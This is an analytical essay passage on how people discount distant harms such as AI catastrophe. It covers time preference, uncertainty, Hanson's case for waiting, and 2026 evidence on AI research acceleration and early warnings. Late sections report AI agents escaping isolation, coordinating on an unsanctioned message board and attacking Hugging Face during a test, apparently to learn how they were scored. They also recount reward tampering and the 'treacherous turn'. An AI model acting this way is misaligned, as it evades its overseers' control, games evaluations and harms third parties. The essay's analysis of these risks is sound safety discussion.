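If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to 1 and only 1 − M is left, because children make up for a person's own death but not for extinction. If such a person's estimate of M rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, a benefit 30 years away drops from 97 percent of full weight to 55 percent. Growiec and Prettner infer the paradox that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

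They allow one exception, for measures that people believe would lower the risk. This exception is very large, because the purpose of prevention is to lower risk. A patient with a dangerous but treatable illness may sensibly save less for retirement, but the prognosis is no reason to refuse treatment.

The model holds M fixed and includes no decision about prevention, but its formula can be used to calculate what prevention would be worth. If population and wellbeing stay constant, humanity's expected future is worth 1/M years of present wellbeing, which is 50 years at a risk of 2 percent a year and 500 years at 0.2 percent. Removing the risk for a single year adds M × 1/M, or one year, whatever the level of risk, because a higher risk makes extinction that year more likely but also shortens the expected future that would be saved. Halving the risk permanently adds 50 years in the more dangerous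 world and 500 in the safer one. High risk can therefore make a lasting improvement less valuable, because the remaining danger may kill everyone anyway. This consideration is legitimate, but it comes nowhere near justifying neglect, since even 50 years of the whole world's wellbeing is an enormous benefit.

The model may help explain neglect, though less than Growiec and Prettner suggest. They observe that governments behave as if M, the probability of extinction, were about zero. If people think extinction is that unlikely, the prospect of it can't be making them impatient. The model applies better to people who accept a warning, become gloomy about the future and spend what they have.

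### How steep the discount would have to be

How much the disagreement over rates matters depends heavily on how far in the future the harm is. The table shows how much of its weight a harm keeps at Stern's rate, Arrow's rate, the 1.5 percent that the economist William Nordhaus used in his work on climate policy, and 3 percent.

| Yearly rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
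|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% (Arrow) | 91% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 86% | 74% | 23% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 74% | 55% | 5% | under 0.0001% |

Stern's rate gives a harm 500 years away about a thousand times as much weight as Nordhaus's does, so a decision about nuclear waste could depend entirely on which rate is right. But even a rate of 3 percent a year reduces the weight of a harm 10 years away by only a quarter.

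A discount rate of about 58 percent a year would cut concern about a harm 10 years away to a hundredth, so one death today would count as much as a hundred deaths in 10 years. The same cut requires a rate of 26 percent for a harm 20 years away, but only 4.7 percent for one a century away. Growiec and Prettner cite an average of 33 percent a year from experiments on individuals. At that rate, a harm 10 years away would keep about 6 percent of its weight. But choices in experiments can reflect doubt and need as well as pure time preference, and none of the defences above supports a rate nearly that high.

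A harm within a decade or two would also fall mostly on people who are already alive. About 0.8 percent of people die each year, so more than four in five of those now living should still be alive in 20 years. Even someone who thought only existing people matter would have little reason to give such a harm less weight because it comes later.

For extinction, the discount rate still affects how much the loss of later generations adds to the harm of the deaths themselves. At 3 percent a year, an endless future of constant wellbeing is worth about as much as 34 years at today's value, and at 0.1 percent it is worth about as much as a thousand. A high rate therefore weakens the argument that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, but it barely reduces the weight of those deaths if they would come soon.

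The person in the earlier example gave a hazard 30 years away 0.01 of full concern, although their beliefs warranted 0.24. They would need a pure time preference of about 11 percent a year to account for the difference. Arrow's 1 percent would reduce 0.24 only to 0.18.

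## Discounting distant harms because the future is uncertain

Uncertainty about the future can reduce concern far more than any defensible rate of pure time preference. Even a perfectly patient person may worry less about a later harm because it may never happen, or because nobody can yet tell how serious it would be. Theorists have found that either doubt can justify a hyperbolic discount curve, which researchers often take as a sign of impatience.

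### Harms that may disappear before they arrive

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the bird should discount the berries exponentially, at the crows' rate of arrival. The same reasoning applies to a distant harm, except that its disappearance is welcome. In any year somebody may find a cure or a safeguard, or some other change may make the danger irrelevant. Economists call the yearly chance of this a hazard rate, but "removal rate" is clearer when what disappears is itself a hazard.

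If the removal rate is λ, the chance that the harm is still coming after t years is e^(−λt). At a known rate of 5 percent a year, this is 0.61 after 10 years and 0.08 after 50. But nobody knows the removal rate for a future pandemic or an AI catastrophe. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed how to allow for this by calculating that chance at every possible rate and averaging the results, with more weight on the likelier rates.

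Suppose the annual rate at which a harm is likely to disappear is either 1 or 9 percent, with equal probability. The chance of the harm remaining after 50 years is 0.61 at the lower rate and 0.01 at the higher one, for an average of 0.31. That is almost four times the chance at a known rate of 5 percent, the average of the two rates. Nearly all the remaining concern comes from the 1 percent case, in which the danger is hard to get rid of.

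Sozou allowed any positive rate, with an exponential prior, which makes low rates likelier than high ones. If the mean rate is k, the average chance of survival is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

with λ running from zero to infinity. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out this calculation. The first part of the integral is the likelihood of each rate, and the second is the chance that the harm survives at that rate. With k at 0.05, a harm 10 years away keeps 1/1.5, or 0.67, of full weight, and a harm 50 years away keeps 1/3.5, or 0.29.

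So a perfectly patient person can discount hyperbolically, and the discount can be large, though it has limits. Reducing concern for a harm 30 years away to a hundredth of its full level in this way would require a k of 3.3, which means expecting half of all such dangers to vanish within four months.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way about rewards. According to *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Sozou's hypothesis requires people's estimates of the chance of getting a reward to fall hyperbolically with delay, and it rules out any further dislike of waiting. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues found that these estimates did fall hyperbolically, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted rewards more. This link is only a correlation, and impatient people may talk themselves into doubting that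 a late payment will arrive.

Anyone who relies on Sozou's argument should also become more concerned as the years pass and the danger remains. If nobody has removed it after 20 years, high removal rates become less plausible, and the expected annual rate falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The chance that the danger lasts another 10 years rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a tax return. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because by late March Congress still hasn't repealed the tax laws and the chore looks less likely to go away. Dasgupta and Maskin show that it can sometimes be rational for people to change their minds if they are unsure when a payoff will come, rather than whether it will. Still,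 someone who justifies low concern about AI by saying the problem will probably be solved in the meantime should grow more worried each year that it isn't.

### Forecasts that get worse with distance

Even a harm that is certain to come may be hard to judge from far away. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, showed that a person who is perfectly patient but sees the future poorly will behave as if they discounted it. The argument has four steps:

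1. The person forecasts how bad an event will be. The forecast is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low.
2. The person also has a prior, meaning a view of how bad events of this kind usually are. It has a mean, μ, and a variance, V, which measures how much such events differ from one another.
3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining new evidence with earlier beliefs, tells the person to take a weighted average of forecast and prior. If the error has variance E and both follow bell curves, the forecast gets the weight V / (V + E), and the prior mean gets the rest.
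4. Errors grow with the horizon. If each further year adds the same amount, e, to the variance of the error, then E = et. Dividing top and bottom by V gives the forecast a weight of

D(t) = 1 / (1 + at)

where a is e/V, the noise that each year adds compared with the real variation between events.

When a is 0.1, a forecast about an event 10 years away gets half the weight, and one about an event 30 years away gets a quarter. If the prior mean is zero and a harm would do 100 units of damage, people will on average estimate the damage at 50 units from 10 years away and 25 units from 30. An observer who knew the true figure might conclude that people care less about later harm, even though they care equally about every year.

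Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who notices a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would do 4 units of damage, and steering around it would be as bad as 2 units of damage. Potholes do 1 unit of damage on average, with a variance of 1, and the error in her forecast at this distance has a variance of 9. Her forecast therefore gets a tenth of the weight, and on average she will expect damage of 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1), or 1.3 units. Because this is less than 2, she drives on and hits the pothole. She made the right choice given what she could see, and she didn't make it because she cared too little about the next few seconds.

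The same mathematics can describe people who think less about distant events. Suppose an event has 20 parts to picture, and picturing each part takes one step of thought for every year until the event. Someone who can take 60 steps can picture all 20 parts of an event 3 years away, but only 2 parts of an event 30 years away, so they respond a tenth as much to the later event. Gabaix and Laibson observe that people often treat such neglect as irrational, although it may be the best use of limited attention.

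This may be the strongest defence of ordinary people who rarely think about catastrophes decades away, since one person can do little about them and gains little from understanding them accurately. It is a weaker defence of a government, which can act on what it learns and can pay people to think about them. Under the model, larger stakes justify more effort to understand them accurately.

Gabaix and Laibson also deny that this kind of discounting shows what people really value, because it would vanish if people could see the future clearly. They recommend helping people forecast better. They cite an experiment in which monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same delays came in a task that resembled foraging. The monkeys were just as patient in both tasks, but they understood the foraging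 task better.

### Why the starting point matters

As a forecast loses weight, the estimate moves toward the prior mean, which need not be zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the prior mean is a benefit of 1 unit and a is again 0.1. An event that will do 1 unit of harm then looks neutral from 10 years away and beneficial from further off. An event that will bring half a unit of benefit looks better the further away it is.

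Poor foresight can also make a distant harm seem worse than it is. Suppose a person believes that hazards of a certain kind do 40 units of damage on average, but the one in question would do 10. From 30 years away, the average estimate is 40 − 0.25 × (40 − 10), or 32.5 units, which is over three times the actual damage. The argument from noisy forecasts therefore supports low concern only if the person already had good reason to expect little harm.

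Gabaix and Laibson think priors will often be near zero, partly because good and bad events are both common. That seems reasonable for their examples of potholes and trips to Philadelphia, but it is less convincing for dangers that have attracted attention because they might be catastrophic. For AI, a person's prior depends heavily on the comparison they start from. Someone who thinks of past alarms about new technology will start with a low estimate of the danger, while someone who thinks of what happened to other animals when humans became more capable will start with a high one. Poor foresight gives both a reason to stay close to their initial estimates, but no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

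The formula also relies on the bell curves, which suit potholes because nearly all are small and none are enormous. If a class of events includes rare ones thousands of times worse than average, an alarming forecast deserves more weight than the formula gives it, because such an event is a more believable explanation for the forecast.

### An uncertain date is not a late date

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that deep disagreement among experts about when transformative AI will arrive should leave everyone with a wide spread of possible dates. People may instead take such uncertainty to mean that a danger is a long way off. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives within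 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100.

A spread this wide includes a substantial chance of early dates. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A government that assumed it would arrive in 2038 and planned to start preparing in 2031 would, by his estimate, have about a one in five chance of starting too late. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

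Even people known for predicting early dates for advanced AI spread their forecasts over a wide range of years. Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives at least a 10 percent chance that it will arrive after 2050.

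Replacing a spread of dates with its average also understates how much concern is warranted. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to come in 5, 30 or 100 years, an average of 45 years. Under Sozou's formula, with k at 0.05, a harm 45 years away keeps 31% of its weight. Harms at the three possible dates keep 80%, 40% and 17%, which average to 46%. This average is higher because the curve is steepest near the present, so the early date raises the weight more than the late date lowers it.

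Ord's dates are for the arrival of transformative AI, not for a disaster. Someone who accepts his one in five chance that it arrives within five years, and who thinks it has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, should put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives in that time at 2 percent. A more optimistic person might put it far lower, but they would be relying on a belief that the technology is safe, and they should defend that belief instead of pointing to the date.

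The spread also leaves a substantial chance of late dates, and Ord warns against relying entirely on an early one. One reader of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepted the wide spread but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival.

AI forecasts have been noisy. Ord reports that the average forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. This is a fair reason to give any single forecast less weight. The earlier forecast of 50 years was just as unreliable, though, and people who were reassured by it had less time than they thought.

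### Counting the same doubt twice

The person in the running example put the chance that the 30-year hazard still arises and nobody solves it first at 0.4. Doubts about whether present work would be useful then lowered their concern to 0.24 of its full level. Sozou's formula with k = 0.05 also gives 0.4 at 30 years, since 1/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = 0.4. Both 0.4 figures reflect the same doubt, that the harm may disappear before it arrives.

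A person could easily apply both. After reaching 0.24, they might multiply by 0.4 again because the distant future feels very uncertain, which gives 0.096. They might then take a quarter of that, on the grounds that a forecast 30 years ahead deserves only a quarter of the weight, which gives 0.024. Each step has a respectable argument behind it, but the result is a tenth of the concern that the person's beliefs warrant. The person actually gave the hazard 0.01, so double counting could explain most of the 24-fold gap without any impatience or lack of sympathy.

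In Dasgupta and Maskin's account of the blackbird, the discount rate is the chance per day that the crows come. Once the bird has allowed for the crows, it has no further reason to discount the berries for risk. Likewise, a person who has already lowered the probability of a harm because the future is hard to predict has no further reason to discount the harm for that uncertainty.

Gabaix and Laibson's argument does justify discounting someone else's estimate, because that estimate is evidence the reader has not yet weighed. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, and a reader who would otherwise have said 2 percent gives the expert a quarter of the weight. The reader should settle on 2 + 0.25 × 18, or 6.5 percent, and act on that figure. Taking a quarter of it as well, because such forecasts are unreliable, would count the expert's unreliability twice.

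Being unsure of a probability is no reason to lower it. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent should use the average, 10 percent, when deciding how much to spend on prevention today. The doubt may make further research worthwhile, but it applies equally to the low figure and the high one.

### The same curve without any delay

Both arguments for patient discounting show how a careful reasoner could arrive at a hyperbolic curve. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether people arrive at it by mistake. They gave 500 people two versions of the same problem. In one, participants said how much money now they would value as much as a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months. In the other, called the mirror, they valued an immediate payment that started at $50 and was reduced by 4 percent 12 times. The mirror involves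 no waiting or risk, and it has a correct answer: 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64.

Participants' choices followed the same pattern in both versions. They undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times, which resembles hyperbolic discounting. Enke and colleagues calculated the yearly discount that each choice implied. With real delays of up to seven years, it fell by 5.6 percentage points for every additional year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every additional 12 steps, 86 percent as much. People who gave low values in one version also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.34).

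In a second experiment, 645 people made choices about delayed payments, said how sure they were of each answer, and faced some of the choices twice. They had some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions and changed their answers to 60 percent of the repeated choices. When people were both certain and consistent, the yearly discount fell with delay only a tenth as much as it did otherwise. The same link between doubt and hyperbolic choices appeared among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers. Choices also became more hyperbolic when the problems were made harder for another 302 people, who had 25 seconds to work out amounts or dates written as sums.

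Enke and colleagues conclude that error accounts for at least 90 percent of the fall in discount rates. That figure is less secure than the mirror result, because people who are certain and consistent may differ from others in ways other than accuracy. Some of the preference for immediate payment also seems genuine. When the researchers moved both payments several months into the future, participants became slightly more patient in choices with real delays, but not in the mirror versions.

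In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) criticized the mirror method, which Oprea had earlier used to study gambles. They found that 75 percent of his participants had made mistakes on questions that tested whether they understood the task, and that the rest mostly valued the riskless mirrors correctly. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answered that his result still held for the average valuation among those who made no mistakes, though not for the median.

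On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explained how confusion alone could produce such results, since confused people tend to choose answers near the middle of the scale. The same could happen with delays. A participant who always answers about $25 will undervalue $50 shrunk once, which is worth $48, and overvalue $50 shrunk 84 times, which is worth $1.62. These would still be errors, but they might come partly from the experiment rather than from how people ordinarily think about time.

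Enke and colleagues say that models like Gabaix and Laibson's can't explain the mirrors without reinterpretation, because those models attribute the noise to the passage of time. A fairly simple reinterpretation is to replace years with steps in the formula, assuming that noise builds up with each step of a calculation and that people lean toward some middling value when they are unsure. In the experiments, people's doubt and the spread of their answers both grew with the number of steps.

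The two accounts describe largely the same mechanism, and both imply that a hyperbolic curve is poor evidence of what people value. They differ on whether people could have done better, because the driver had no way to see the pothole clearly, while anyone with a calculator could have found the $30.64.

Sozou's argument is about what a careful person should do when the removal rate is unknown, so no experiment on how people actually choose could refute it. But the argument can't explain these choices, because the mirrors paid out at once and the researchers told participants to assume the delayed payments were certain. So we can't tell from the shape of someone's discounting whether they reasoned well about uncertainty or got confused by the arithmetic.

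The errors that Enke and colleagues found also do little to explain the neglect of distant hazards. Their participants undervalued payments a few steps away and overvalued payments many steps away. If people made the same mistake about harms, they would worry too little about next year's harms and too much about harms decades away. This is a large extrapolation from small sums of money and delays of at most seven years, but it suggests that difficulty with compounding is not the reason people are complacent about the far future.

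## Waiting for better knowledge and later solutions

People usually learn more about a hazard as it gets closer, so even someone who takes a distant hazard seriously may have good reason to put off working on it. The economist Robin Hanson has long made this argument about AI. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he agreed that AI would one day be a large part of the world and deserve a fair amount of effort, but he thought 2019 was probably too early for that effort.

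### Hanson's argument

Hanson assumes that AI will develop much as energy and transport did. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes many suppliers competing with systems that have similar abilities and improve gradually, while people mostly deal with problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do far more damage, but governments already face the risk of coups by human officers, and Hanson thinks their usual methods of preventing them are mostly good enough.

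Waiting brings knowledge, and Hanson thinks detailed knowledge of real systems has usually been the key to controlling them. Engineers look for faults in a nuclear plant by going through an actual design and asking what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke. They couldn't do this with only the idea of a nuclear plant. In the interview, Hanson said it would have been crazy to build up a field of study on nuclear war or social media addiction in the year 1000, because people would have known so little about either.

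Waiting also leaves more money to spend. At a real return of 5 percent a year, $1 million invested now pays for $4.3 million of research in 30 years, by people who know what the problem is. This supports Hanson's advice to save for later work on AI risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk and spending the money on something else.

Hanson allowed one exception. Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI might suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, a scenario known as "foom". If nobody can predict when this will begin or influence events once it does, people have to prepare now. Hanson accepted that reasoning but thought the scenario unlikely, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements.

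Suppose people expect human-level AI in 200 years on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take roughly 200 years, give or take perhaps 10 percent, so it won't arrive next year.

As evidence, Hanson pointed to locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and to academic citations, which are not concentrated in a few great papers in any field. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that citations are widely spread because researchers work on many different problems, and that one of those problems may still be solved suddenly. Mathematicians did not know how close they were to proving the Poincaré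 conjecture, a century-old problem in geometry, until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. The objection is fair as far as citations go, but a conjecture is a narrow problem, and Hanson claimed that sudden advances in narrow areas average out across something as broad as all mental work.

Hanson also worried that raising the alarm too early would erode people's trust. Enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that the time for space colonization had come, and he expected the public to ignore them even when they were finally right. Still, he wanted a small group of 10 to 100 people to keep asking whether it was time to act on AI risk, and he suggested a system for tracking progress so that they would know.

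### What waiting is worth

Economists call the gain from postponing a decision until more is known the option value of waiting. Arrow and another economist, Anthony Fisher, analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas. Suppose a dam would be worth 12, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. The valley is worth 10 on average, so a government that had to decide today would build the dam. If the government can wait until it knows the valley's value, it will keep the valley half the time and build the dam the other half, for an average value of 16. Waiting therefore gains 4, minus the cost of the delay.

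The gain arises because the government can build later but can't restore a flooded valley. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favours postponing irreversible steps. Money spent on preventing a hazard is gone for good, which is a reason to wait. But a catastrophe is also permanent. If the irreversible step is building a dangerous AI, the same reasoning favours postponing the AI rather than the safety work.

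A simple case with two periods shows what the choice depends on. Acting now costs 10 and removes a 20 percent chance of losing 100. The alternative is to wait and see. If the hazard turns out to be real, people spot it in time with probability q and deal with it for 5. Otherwise they lose the 100. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 19q

With perfect warning, waiting costs 1 on average, compared with 10 for acting now. With no warning, waiting costs 20. Waiting is better only if q is above 10/19, or about 0.53. The person in the running example thought there was an even chance that somebody would solve the problem later. If q is 0.5, waiting costs 10.5, so acting now is slightly better for that person.

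The chance of warning that people need depends on how likely and how large the harm is:

| Chance that the hazard is real | Loss if nobody stops it | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.95 |

A sceptic who puts the danger at 10 percent or less can wait without relying much on warning, but someone who accepts a 20 percent chance of an enormous loss can wait only if warning is nearly certain.

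These figures assume that early action is sure to work, which Hanson doubts. If it had only a 50 percent chance of working, it would prevent at most half of an expected loss of 20, so it would be worth its cost of 10 only if there were no hope of a later response. In the year 1000, work on preventing nuclear war had almost no chance of succeeding, so no value of q could have justified it. People who disagree about waiting may therefore agree about q but disagree about whether anyone can do useful work yet.

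### What has to go right

Waiting succeeds only if a clear sign of danger appears, the situation is still reversible then, and somebody is able and willing to respond. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and waiting costs slightly more than acting now. At 90 percent each, q is 0.73 and waiting costs only about 6, so fairly small differences in optimism can reverse the decision.

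Hanson mostly argues for the first condition, that signs of danger will be visible before it is too late. The LessWrong reply disputes whether people could then respond. It describes a scenario in which AI develops gradually over a decade or two, with accidents getting worse every year. Everyone can see the problem, but each proposed solution either fails or makes the AI less useful, and developers keep experimenting with more powerful designs. Slow progress doesn't help if making human-level AI safe takes five years longer than building it.

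It is also doubtful that people will be willing to act. Hanson himself gave the example of computer security, where he said experts give sober and roughly accurate warnings, most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business concerns, and the problems continue.

His essay suggests liability insurance to protect against other people losing control of AI. Insurance can pay for a crashed car, and the prospect of paying can make an owner careful. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer or kill the people it was supposed to compensate.

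A little early work can improve the odds. Suppose spending 1 now on monitoring raises q from 0.4 to 0.7. Without monitoring, waiting costs 12.4 and acting now is better. Monitoring lowers the total to 7.7, which makes waiting the better choice. Hanson's tracking system is this kind of investment, so his advice is defensible only if someone sets one up.

### Work that has to start early

The earlier estimates that early work might be worth a tenth or ten times as much come from Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. In it, Ord accepted much of Hanson's argument. He compared early researchers to nearsighted people. Nobody could blame the researchers for failing to foresee which work would be wasted, but they could avoid that risk by working later.

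However, Ord thought that certain kinds of work lose value if they start late:

- Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right problem, and a correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Training and better organisation pay off for as long as people go on using them.
- Recruiting multiplies later effort, and Ord thought one early hour of it could well produce a hundred extra hours.
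- Some research has to go through stages in order, as builders have to finish one storey before they start the next.

Money can't replace time in the last case. If a solution needs three stages of five years each, people who start ten years before the danger arrives won't finish in time, even if their fund has quadrupled. Ord was least sure about this point, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. When he wrote, the median date for human-level AI in expert surveys was 2040 or 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended concentrating on course setting, training and growth for the next decade and leaving most specific research until later.

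In his 2019 interview, Hanson objected that a research field is worth building only when the time left before people need it roughly matches the time it takes to build. That rule is sensible, but he combined it with a forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, 19 years after the interview. If a field takes ten or twenty years to mature and transformative AI arrives around Ord's date, then under Hanson's rule, people should have started building the field at about the time he advised against it.

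Hanson used construal-level theory to explain why he didn't believe AI researchers' shorter forecasts of 40 or 50 years. He argued that people asked about AI in general think abstractly and overlook the messy obstacles they know from their own work. The large replications described earlier leave little support for that explanation. His better evidence was that the researchers gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs. This inconsistency shows that the forecasts were unreliable, but they could have been too early or too late.

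Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, argued for starting AI safety research early in a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Readers had objected that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended locking up the punch cards. Alexander replied that some problems affect so many kinds of minds that people can study them before knowing how any particular one will be designed. His main example was a system that learns from rewards and finds that it can tamper with the reward. He recalled a program that was supposed to evolve useful code and instead produced code that set its own score to an absurdly high number.

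He also gave reasons not to leave the problem to later researchers, even though they would understand AI better:

1. Tests on weaker systems may mislead them. An AI told to cure cancer will look for medicines while people can still switch it off, but might do something terrible once they can't. Alexander took this idea, the "treacherous turn", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
2. Progress from human-level to far more capable AI might take days or months, too short a time for exhaustive testing.
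3. Hard problems often take longer than anyone expects. In 1956 leading researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

The treacherous turn is the most serious of these for Hanson's position, because it would make early experience misleading as well as incomplete. Alexander was over 95 percent confident that AI would eventually far surpass people and that human survival would then depend on its goals, but only about 50 percent confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and about as confident that it was unwise to wait. At the time, he disagreed with someone like Hanson about early research less than the tone of the debate suggests.

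A later solution to AI risk also depends on people working to produce it, whereas the blackbird waiting for its raspberries can't influence whether the crows come. Suppose a problem needs 100 researchers and 1,000 people could do the work. Any one of them might reasonably leave it to the other 999, but if they all do, the solution never arrives. An individual can therefore be right to expect a later solution and do nothing, while a government that reasons the same way may remove its own grounds for expecting one.

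### Hanson's conditions in 2026

Parts of Hanson's view have held up well. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies sell AI systems of comparable ability, and no single system has overwhelmed the rest. People have also been able to detect and study AI misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

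This is the sort of concrete failure that Hanson wanted people to learn from. It also supports Alexander, because the agents seem to have acted mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is close to the reward tampering he had described 11 years earlier. The incident makes it more likely that some warning will precede a disaster, but we can't infer from it how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

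A company that slows down for safety may lose ground to its competitors. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown even as the company described its progress towards AI that improves itself. His statement is evidence that people in a position to respond have seen the danger, but only weak evidence that any of the companies will slow down.

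METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

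Faster progress leaves less time between a warning and the danger it warns of. Suppose a warning comes when dangerous AI is three years away at the old pace, and an adequate response takes two years. At 1.9 times the old pace, only 1.6 years are left and the response comes too late. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times, which would leave 2.1 years, just enough. Nobody knows how long a response would take, but in this example METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether it would come in time.

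There are other reasons to be cautious about the finding. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The measurements cover what the models can do, but not how dangerous they are or whether safety research has sped up as well.

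Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the result is more significant than it seems. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, but raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

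That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR measured. It assumes that no shortage of computing power or ideas will slow the process. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly do so over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A doubled pace is also compatible with Hanson's view that progress consists of many small steps, and does not amount to foom. But it undermines the assumption that small steps leave plenty of time, since people can take them very quickly.

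The assessment also tests whether warnings come when people need them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes, as Anthropic had, that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra thought, from her reading of METR's assessment, that it had already done so.

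Hanson could reasonably call this a success, since something like his tracking system exists and detected the change before any catastrophe. But if METR's suspicion is right, the warning came nearly four months after the models crossed the line, even though it came from a company that had given the evaluators unusual access. A developer that didn't allow such access might give no warning.

### Will AI supply the later solutions?

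The most optimistic reason for waiting is that AI itself will make AI safe. This is a more specific version of the faith in technical progress that some survey respondents express. OpenAI stated this hope in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do safety research.

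Whether this would help depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with the research that leads to dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away at the old pace and the safety problem needs ten years of work. If AI doubles the speed of both, the danger arrives in three years and the solution in five. For the solution to arrive first, AI would have to make safety research more than 3.3 times as fast while only doubling the speed of the other research. Safety research may well be harder to speed up, because AI has advanced most clearly on tasks whose answers people can check, and researchers often lack a reliable test of whether a system would behave well in a situation it has never faced.

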